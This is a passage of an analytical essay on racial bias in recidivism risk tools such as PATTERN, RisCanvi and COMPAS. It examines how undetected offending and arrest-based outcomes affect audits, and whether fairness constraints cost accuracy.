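A negative number means that PATTERN overpredicts the group's risk relative to White men. It also overpredicts for Black women, by 7.9 points, up from 6.9 for those released a year earlier. It underpredicts for Native Americans, and more than half of the Native American men it rated minimum or low risk had a new arrest or return.

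Northpointe's defence of COMPAS, that its scores were equally reliable for Black and White defendants, does not apply here because a flag was less reliable for Black men. Black men without a new arrest or return were also about twice as likely to have been flagged as White men without one. Chouldechova's formula gives a rough estimate of how much the lower reliability contributed to this difference. If flags had been right 72% of the time for Black men, as they were for White men, and nothing else had changed, the false positive rate for Black men would have been about 30%. That would close half the gap with White men, whose rate was 19%.

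The direction reverses for violence, where PATTERN underpredicts arrests of Black men. Their violent arrest rate was 4.9 percentage points higher than that of White men with the same violence score.

How this translates to reoffending depends on detection. Take White men with a 50% rate of general recidivism and Black men with the same score and a rate of 43.4%. If police detected 75% of the White reoffenders and 65% of the Black ones, about 67% of each group would have reoffended and the overprediction would vanish. If police detected more of the Black reoffenders, as the figures for drug offences suggest, the true overprediction would be larger than the audit found. For violence, the lower arrest rates for Black offenders in the 16 states suggest that the true underprediction could exceed 4.9 points. (Those rates are for offences and not for people, so this is only an indication.)

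The National Institute of Justice acknowledges concerns about bias in both the criminal history items and the arrest-based outcome, and says it is often difficult or impossible to tell a genuine group difference from a systemic one. It also considers whether changing arrest rates caused PATTERN's overprediction, as they did among the Chicago children. Changing rates may have contributed, but PATTERN already overpredicted for Black women in the data its designers used to build it.

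The Bureau of Prisons announced in September 2023 that it was working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a reconviction measure. The reviewers hoped the measure might reduce the racial differences but did not know when the data would be ready. Since reconviction also depends on prosecutors and courts, smaller differences on the new measure would not necessarily mean better predictions of reoffending.

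The next group of releases will be harder to interpret. Everyone in the 2024 audit left prison before PATTERN came into use in January 2020, so their scores could not have affected their treatment. Later groups may have earned extra credits because of their scores. The reviewers also warn that the pandemic and the unrest of 2020 may have changed policing and arrests. That concern applies to the 2024 results too, since the three-year follow-up ran into 2022.

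Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque, who were involved in these reviews, have since tried to fix the calibration. Their paper *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models* (2025) adds a penalty to the fitting process that grows when people of different races with the same score have different rearrest rates. With this penalty alone, the model can produce perverse rules, such as treating a more serious criminal history as a sign of lower risk, so they also require the score to rise with criminal history and fall with participation in programmes.

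The overall AUC fell only from 0.78 to 0.77, and no racial group lost more than about 0.02, so calibration can be made fairer without much loss of accuracy. But the penalty pulls the scores towards equal rearrest rates, and in the Northside and Southside example that same change makes an even-handed tool uneven.

### RisCanvi in Catalonia

RisCanvi uses a much later entry in the record as its measure of recidivism, a return to prison to serve a new sentence. In 2024, Catalonia's justice department published an outside audit of RisCanvi by the firm Dribia. According to Singh and Castillo, external audits found that RisCanvi misses many of the people who return and that its false positive rate differs significantly between Spanish nationals and foreigners. Dribia recommended replacing RisCanvi with CatBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees and is hard for a person to check.

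Singh and Castillo tested that advice in 2026. They labelled 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, about 17 times as many as were used to build RisCanvi, and fitted CatBoost and SLIM, a simple points system that adds up whole numbers for each feature. The table gives the results for people released in 2019. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of returners the model flags and the share of non-returners it does not flag, so a model that flags nobody scores 50%.

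| Model | False positive rate | False negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 5.2% | 84.3% | 55.3% |
| CatBoost | 46.6% | 12.1% | 70.7% |
| SLIM | 43.0% | 17.0% | 70.0% |
| Lowest score from a pool of points systems | 27.8% | 31.1% | 70.6% |

The points system did almost as well as CatBoost, which supports Dressel and Farid's conclusion with newer data from another country and a different outcome. The comparison with RisCanvi is less clear, since some of its poor results come from its high cutoff, which flags very few people.

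The way Singh and Castillo trained their models resembles ProPublica's mistake. For releases from 2015 to 2018, they used only people who had returned to prison, because nobody can confirm that a person has stayed out for five years until the five years are over. As a result, about 55% of the training cases were returners, compared with 29% in the 2019 test. Unlike ProPublica, they did this knowingly and kept the test data complete, and they report that the alternatives they tried were less accurate. Still, the high share of returners in the training data helps explain why the new models flag so many people who do not return.

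They mainly asked whether it matters which model a prison picks. They collected 78 points systems that were about equally accurate on the training data and had similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. The systems weighted the same features quite differently. Even so, two systems picked at random agreed on about 91% of people on average, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%.

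The models could have agreed far less often. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r × (K − r) pairs disagree about that person, so total disagreement is greatest when errors are spread evenly across people. For a large pool of models with an average error rate of e, the lowest possible agreement is roughly 1 − 2e(1 − e). If e is 35%, about SLIM's rate in 2019, that comes to 54%.

For the remaining 30% or so, mostly people near the cutoff, the label can depend on which model is used. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest score from any model in the pool, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. This method, shown in the last row of the table, cut the largest gap in false positive rates between groups from 7.5 points with RisCanvi to 0.5. They acknowledge that it misses more returners than a single new model does. It probably works well partly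 because it offsets the surplus of returners in the training data, one of the two reasons they give.

All 78 models were trained on the same returns to prison, so their agreement is not evidence that those returns track reoffending. Singh and Castillo reject rearrest as an outcome partly because arrest rates often differ between groups, but a new prison sentence normally begins with an arrest, so those differences can affect returns to prison too.

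In the audit's data, 42% of foreigners and 37% of Spanish nationals returned to prison. Foreigners may reoffend more often, but the same figures would appear if 70% of each group reoffended and 60% of the foreign reoffenders returned to prison, compared with 53% of the Spanish ones. A model that predicted return to prison with equal error rates for both groups would pass the audit in either case.

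## Audits that estimate the offending the records miss

Some researchers have calculated how many reoffenders would have to be missing from the arrest records to overturn an audit's findings. Others have estimated undetected crime from surveys and added it to the data.

### How many hidden reoffenders would change the result

Fogliato and colleagues used a sensitivity analysis, which tests how wrong an assumption has to be before a conclusion fails. The unknown is α, the share of a group who reoffend without it appearing in the records. They calculated the best and worst case for each of a range of α values, without estimating α itself.

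They leave out false arrests and assume that police detect every Black reoffender, so only White defendants can be hidden reoffenders. The detection assumption is unrealistic, but α can also stand for the extra share of hidden reoffenders among White defendants compared with Black defendants.

Nobody knows whether the tool flagged the hidden reoffenders, so each measure of error has a range. Let m be the share of White defendants who had a new charge and whom the tool failed to flag, and let f be the share who had one and whom it did flag. Then:

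m / (m + f + α) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (m + α) / (m + f + α)

The lower limit applies if the tool flagged all the hidden reoffenders, and the upper limit if it flagged none of them.

In ProPublica's published COMPAS data, 390 of every 1,000 White defendants had a new charge, and COMPAS failed to flag 186 of them. If another 120 reoffended without being charged, the White reoffending rate would rise to 51%, the recorded rate for Black defendants. COMPAS would then have missed between 186 and 306 of the 510 White reoffenders, depending on how many of the additional 120 it had flagged. The same method gives ranges for the other measures.

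| Measure | White, recorded | White, if 12% are hidden reoffenders | Black, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 48% | 36% to 60% | 28% |
| False positive rate | 23% | 5% to 29% | 45% |
| Positive predictive value | 59% | 59% to 93% | 63% |

If Black and white defendants reoffended at the same 51% rate, COMPAS would still have wrongly flagged a much larger share of the Black defendants who did not reoffend than of the white defendants who did not. Northpointe's defenders could not then answer ProPublica by saying that the error rates differed because more Black defendants reoffended.

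Counting hidden White reoffenders also can't narrow both gaps in error rates. The actual false negative rate for White defendants is a weighted average of the recorded 48% and the share of hidden reoffenders COMPAS failed to flag, so it is lower than recorded only if COMPAS flagged more than 52% of those hidden reoffenders. The false positive rate is higher than recorded only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23% of them. Both can't be true, so at least one gap must be wider than the records suggest, however many White reoffenders are hidden.

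That conclusion depends on the records being complete for Black defendants. Fogliato and colleagues show that the ranges can be calculated for each group separately, but whether the gap then widens or narrows depends on how many offenders the records miss in each group and how those people scored. If police miss more Black robbers than White ones, as the figures from the 16 states suggest, the true gaps could be narrower.

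### Twenty people at one score

COMPAS had an AUC of about 0.69 for both Black and White defendants. If 5% of White defendants reoffended without a new charge, the true AUC for White defendants could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. If 12% did, it could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than a coin toss, to 0.84. The AUC would be lowest if these hidden reoffenders had the lowest scores among people without a new charge, and highest if they had the highest scores.

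Fogliato and colleagues describe their worst cases as probably too pessimistic. In their simulation, hidden reoffenders were spread across the range of scores. If police missed White reoffenders at random, the true AUC would be about 0.74 when 12% are hidden, according to a formula in the paper's supplement.

Northpointe's main defence of COMPAS was its calibration, which is fragile. A standard test compares the recorded reoffending rates of Black and White defendants at each of the ten scores and checks whether the differences are larger than chance would explain. COMPAS passes, but it would fail if just 20 White defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended without being detected. White defendants already had a higher rate of new charges than Black defendants at that score, and the extra 20 would widen the difference. If undetected reoffenders could number at most a tenth of those detected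 at each score, it would take 30 of them, with scores of 6, 7 and 8, for COMPAS to fail.

These are the most damaging arrangements possible, so they show only that passing the test is weak evidence. The test also measures whether a difference is likely to be due to chance, so even a small difference can fail it. A second test, based on regression, is more informative. COMPAS could fail that test if 4% of White defendants were hidden reoffenders, depending on their scores, and at about 7% it would fail whatever their scores were. At 7%, there would be 70 hidden reoffenders for every 390 detected, so White reoffenders would be 15% less likely to be caught than Black ones. A gap of that size is plausible for drug offences, but for violent offences the evidence suggests a gap in the opposite direction.

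### A Pennsylvania tool that seemed too harsh on White offenders

Reoffenders whom the records miss can also make a well-calibrated tool look biased. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission reported that its own risk tool appeared to overestimate the risk of White offenders. Fogliato and colleagues did not have access to that tool, so they built one from the commission's data on people sentenced between 2004 and 2006. Their tool also appeared to overestimate the risk of White offenders, who had fewer rearrests than Black offenders with the same score.

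Of the 31,607 White offenders in this test, 13,552 had a new arrest. The researchers found that the tool would pass the calibration test if as few as 1,001 others had reoffended without being arrested, or 6.9% of all White reoffenders. Most of these 1,001 would need scores in the top half of the scale, where the apparent overestimate was largest.

The regression coefficient for being White is negative, which means White offenders had fewer rearrests than their scores implied. The tool therefore overestimated their risk of rearrest, and the one passage in the paper that says it underestimated their risk must be a slip. Counting White reoffenders whom the records miss can only raise the White rate, which would make an underestimate worse.

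A designer who trusted the original audit would lower White offenders' scores, widening the racial gap in scores. If White reoffenders are about 7% less likely to be caught, this correction could create a bias where there was none. If still more of them go uncaught, the tool could be underestimating White offenders' risk. The analysis shows how large a detection gap would matter, but other data are needed to determine whether the gap exists.

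### Adding undetected crimes to Harris County's records

Zilka and colleagues tried to supply those data for Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. They took court records from 1992 to 2012 for a random sample of 10,000 people and calculated each person's score on four tools. Then they compared the scores of Black and White people of the same sex and age group who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence.

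Matched this way, Black people scored slightly higher than White people on average. The gaps were much larger when the researchers added estimates of undetected crimes and matched people on their estimated offending. The table shows how far Black people's scores were above White people's, as a percentage of each tool's range.

| Tool | Same arrests | Same estimated offending |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new-arrest score | 1.1 | 7.1 |
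| PSA, violent-arrest score | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| OGRS3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| VPRAI | 2.8 | 10.7 |

On the PSA's six-point scale for new arrests, a gap of 7.1% is about a third of a point.

The estimates start from the number of arrests in each age, sex and race group. Suppose the files contain 100 drug arrests of young White men and 100 of young Black men, and surveys suggest that 2% of the White men's drug offences and 4% of the Black men's lead to an arrest. Dividing arrests by the arrest rate gives 5,000 offences by the White men and 2,500 by the Black men.

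Some of those offences were the work of people who had never been arrested and so are not in the files. The researchers use a number, λ, for the share that belongs to people who are:

undetected offences to assign = λ × estimated offences − arrests

In the main analysis λ is 1, so the example leaves 4,900 undetected offences for the White men and 2,400 for the Black men.

A weighted lottery then assigns these offences to individuals. Each man's weight is the average number of undetected offences per person in his group, plus ω (1 in the main analysis) times his own arrests for that offence. If there are 1,000 young White men, a man with no drug arrests has a weight of 4.9 and a man with one has a weight of 5.9, so the arrest makes little difference. An arrest matters much more for offences that police usually solve. If there were only 100 undetected robberies to assign, the weights would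 be 0.1 and 1.1, and a man with one robbery arrest would be 11 times as likely to be assigned each robbery as a man with none. Only arrests within a recent window count, ten years in the main analysis, so that a single arrest at 18 does not keep adding crimes to a man's record at 40.

The gap grows because the tools count entries in the record. If a Black man and a White man have each committed 50 drug offences, the Black man will have two arrests on average and the White man one, so the Black man will score higher. Matching on arrests hides this by comparing the Black man with a White man who has committed twice as many offences.

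The direction of the result therefore follows largely from the arrest rates used as inputs. The study adds an estimate of how much unequal detection could matter for tools in use. It compares scores with past offending, not later offending. To conclude that the tools overestimate Black people's risk relative to White people's, we have to assume that people with the same past offending are equally likely to reoffend.

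### How far the Harris County estimates can be trusted

No data were available on how undetected crimes are spread among individuals, so Zilka and colleagues repeated the analysis with different assumptions. They varied λ from 0.3 to 1, ω from 1 to 10, and the time window from 5 to 20 years. They also changed how they grouped people by number of offences and how they smoothed the arrest rates. The gap between Black and White people persisted throughout, and its size depended more on the tool than on λ or ω.

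Estimating λ separately for each group made the gaps slightly smaller. White offenders are more likely never to have been arrested, and those who never were have no file, so the comparison leaves them out, as in the selection problem from Eastgate and Westgate.

The arrest rates are a bigger weakness because they come from national surveys, while the arrests come from one county. Even an average for a single state can be misleading, as the gap between Memphis and Nashville shows.

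To test this, the researchers multiplied the arrest rates for Black people by two, three and five. At five times the original rates, the gap on the PSA's new-arrest score doubled to 14.2%. They did not try lower rates, reasoning that a smaller disparity would not increase the harm. This choice is reasonable for showing how bad the problem could get, but it does not show whether the gap would shrink or disappear if Harris County's police were more even-handed than the national average.

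The surveys can be inaccurate too, because people may misreport their own crimes and because prisoners and destitute people are often missing. For violent and property crimes, the researchers relied on victims' reports, including their impressions of the offender's race. The sources also record race differently.

The results for Hispanic people are much less reliable. Once the researchers added undetected crimes, the gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic White people barely changed for the PSA's two scores and shrank for OGRS3 and the VPRAI. But the victim survey included too few Hispanic offenders to estimate their arrest rates, so the researchers used the rates for White people for everything except drug offences and drink-driving. That substitution removes most of the difference the method is supposed to measure. The results also varied greatly with λ and ω, and the main analysis happened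 to use the λ value that gave the smallest gap. So the small gaps are not good evidence that the tools treat Hispanic people evenly.

Zilka and colleagues recommend that designers give less weight to arrests for offences such as drug possession, where the chance of arrest is thought to vary most between groups. They also want auditors to use local arrest rates, which would require better data than most places have.

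### Whether race causes a higher COMPAS score

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that a fairer tool need not lose any accuracy that matters. They first try to show that race causes higher COMPAS scores.

One audit used 60,789 records of COMPAS scores from ProPublica's data to compare Black people with others who had similar recorded characteristics, using three methods. The first gives some people extra weight so that the two groups have similar characteristics overall. The second pairs each Black person with a similar person from the other group. The third, a causal forest, uses many decision trees to sort people into small groups with similar characteristics. The audit reports that Black people's scores were 12% to 19% higher than those of comparable people.

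These percentages are probably too high. The estimates are 0.124 to 0.190, and COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 with a mean of 3.6. If the estimates are in points on that scale, the gap is only about 3% to 5% of the average score. The article also describes the comparison as controlling for criminal history, but it lists no variables for prior arrests or convictions, so part of the gap may come from longer criminal records.

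Even if done perfectly, this test could not separate biased arrests from differences in offending, because its outcome is the COMPAS score. Suppose a tool adds half a point for each prior arrest. In one city, Black and White people have each committed four offences on average, but police make arrests for half of the Black people's offences and a quarter of the White people's. In another city, police make arrests for half of everyone's offences, but Black people have committed four on average and White people two. In both cities, Black people average two arrests and White people one, so Black people's scores are half a point higher on average. Researchers using the test would find the same "effect of race" in both cities, or no effect in either if they controlled for arrests.

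Using the same methods, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai found that married people's scores were 0.31 to 0.33 lower than those of similar unmarried people, a larger difference than the one for race. They call this a bias as well, but married people may simply commit fewer crimes, and the methods provide no way to distinguish a bias from a real difference.

They also cite, as evidence that biased arrests are the cause, how close their estimates are to the 11% racial gap in pretrial detention that McIntyre and Baradaran found. This similarity is weak evidence because a gap in scores and a gap in detention can be similar in size for unrelated reasons, although they call it a strong indication.

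The researchers also argue that common models amplify bias. In the data, Black people were 2.1 times as likely as others to have a high COMPAS score. When they fitted a standard regression model to the data, Black people were 2.7 times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. However, a cutoff can produce this effect without any bias in arrests. If 60% of one group and 40% of another have high scores, a model given only each person's group will predict a high score for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

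### What the fairness constraints cost

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then fitted models with a fairness constraint, a rule that a model's predictions must satisfy. They first tried demographic parity, which requires the model to flag the same share of each group, and also tried equalised odds, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. They checked the predictions against two years of records for 621 Black people and 623 others, using a version of the data that corrects ProPublica's mistake.

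The article reports the number of right and wrong predictions for each model, from which we can calculate accuracy. Each constrained model has its own unconstrained model for comparison.

| Model | Black people flagged | Accuracy, Black people | Others flagged | Accuracy, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 218 | 72.6% | 82 | 75.8% |
| Demographic parity | 14 | 59.4% | 9 | 72.4% |
| Unconstrained, second comparison | 296 | 74.6% | 135 | 78.5% |
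| Equalised odds | 156 | 74.2% | 63 | 77.5% |
| Flagging nobody | 0 | 57.8% | 0 | 71.3% |

The parity model achieved equality by labelling almost everyone low risk. It was barely more accurate than flagging nobody, and it missed 250 of the 262 Black people who had a new arrest.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that losing accuracy at predicting rearrest is not a real drawback, since rearrest is a biased measure. But the unconstrained model made 82 more correct predictions for Black people than the parity model, and counting undetected crime would probably widen that difference. Among people without a new arrest, the parity model flagged only two, while the unconstrained model flagged 63. If some of them had in fact reoffended, the parity model would rarely have predicted it.

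Wrongful arrests could close the gap only if about 40 of the 155 Black people who were flagged by the unconstrained model and later arrested were innocent. That is not impossible, but the article has no evidence about how many were.

Higher accuracy at predicting violence would not be enough to defend the parity model. Judges care about violent crime, while most new arrests are for something else, and the parity model might well predict violence more accurately. But so would a model that flagged nobody, like the parole board that predicts success for everybody, because few people are arrested for violence within two years.

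The equalised-odds model supports the article's thesis much better. It made only two fewer correct predictions for Black people and six fewer for others, and it wrongly flagged far fewer people in both groups. The gap in false positive rates fell from 17 percentage points to 5. The model missed more of the people who were later arrested, and its false negative rates still differed by 21 points, so it did not fully equalise the odds. A designer could still make this change with little loss of accuracy and without having to argue that arrests are biased.

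### When a constraint can correct the records

Under certain conditions, a constraint can make a model more accurate about the true outcome. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved this in *Recovering from Biased Data* for a constraint called equal opportunity, which requires a risk tool to flag the same share of people with a new arrest in each group.

Suppose Northside and Southside each have 1,000 people, and in each neighbourhood 70% of the higher-risk half and 30% of the lower-risk half reoffend. The most accurate rule is to flag the higher-risk half in both places. Police detect every reoffender in Northside but only a random 60% of those in Southside. The rearrest rate in Southside is therefore 42% in the higher-risk half and 18% in the lower-risk half. An ordinary model flags people who are more likely than not to be rearrested, so it flags nobody in Southside.

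| Model | Accuracy for rearrest | Accuracy for reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint: flags the higher-risk half of Northside only | 70% | 60% |
| Equal opportunity: flags the higher-risk half of both | 66% | 70% |

The constraint works because the reoffenders whom police catch in Southside are a random sample of all reoffenders there. The best rule flags 70% of reoffenders in each neighbourhood, so it also flags 70% of those with a new arrest and satisfies the constraint. The ordinary model flags 70% of rearrested reoffenders in Northside and none in Southside, so it violates the constraint. An auditor with only arrest records would think that the fairness constraint had lowered accuracy by four points, when it had raised accuracy by ten.

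If police instead detected everyone who reoffends in both places, and people in Southside really did reoffend at rates of 42% and 18%, the arrest data and the two models would not change. The middle column of the table would then give the true accuracy, and the constraint would lower it by four points.

Blum and Stangl avoid this problem by assuming that both groups have the same true rate. They acknowledge that this is not always realistic, but point to offences that groups commit at similar rates despite very different arrest rates. Drug use is a plausible example, but robbery is much less plausible because victims' descriptions of offenders suggest that the groups' rates differ.

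The proof also requires police to miss reoffenders at random within a group, and it fails if too much of the population has unreliable records. In the example, if Southside held more than about 71% of the population, the most accurate model satisfying the constraint would flag nobody in either neighbourhood. Sharma and Deshpande (2023) proved in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* that the numerical conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in this setting. Demographic parity, the constraint behind the model that flagged almost nobody, recovers the best rule under a narrower range of conditions.

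Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also state their claim more carefully. They accept that a constraint could correct too much or too little, and say that it doesn't reduce safety if it corrects by no more than the bias in the arrests. That condition is reasonable, but no one can tell from their data whether any particular model meets it.

The sensitivity analysis offers limited support for constraining models to have equal error rates. Fogliato and colleagues fitted two models to the COMPAS data with methods designed to do this. The true error rates of these models could be equal for Black and White defendants if more than 8% of White defendants had reoffended without it appearing in the records. For an ordinary regression model, and for COMPAS itself with a higher cutoff, the error rates stayed unequal whichever White defendants were assumed to be hidden reoffenders, even when they made up 20% of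 the group.

*How to be fair?* (2024) reports experiments in which reweighing, a common method that gives some cases more weight than others, corrected for selection bias but not for label bias.

The best test of a fairness constraint is a dataset with both a biased and an unbiased outcome for the same people. *ABCFair* (2024) used such a dataset on school performance. Among models fitted to the biased outcome, the fairer ones were less accurate when tested on that outcome but more accurate when tested on the unbiased one. Nobody can yet repeat this test for recidivism, because no dataset records who actually reoffended.
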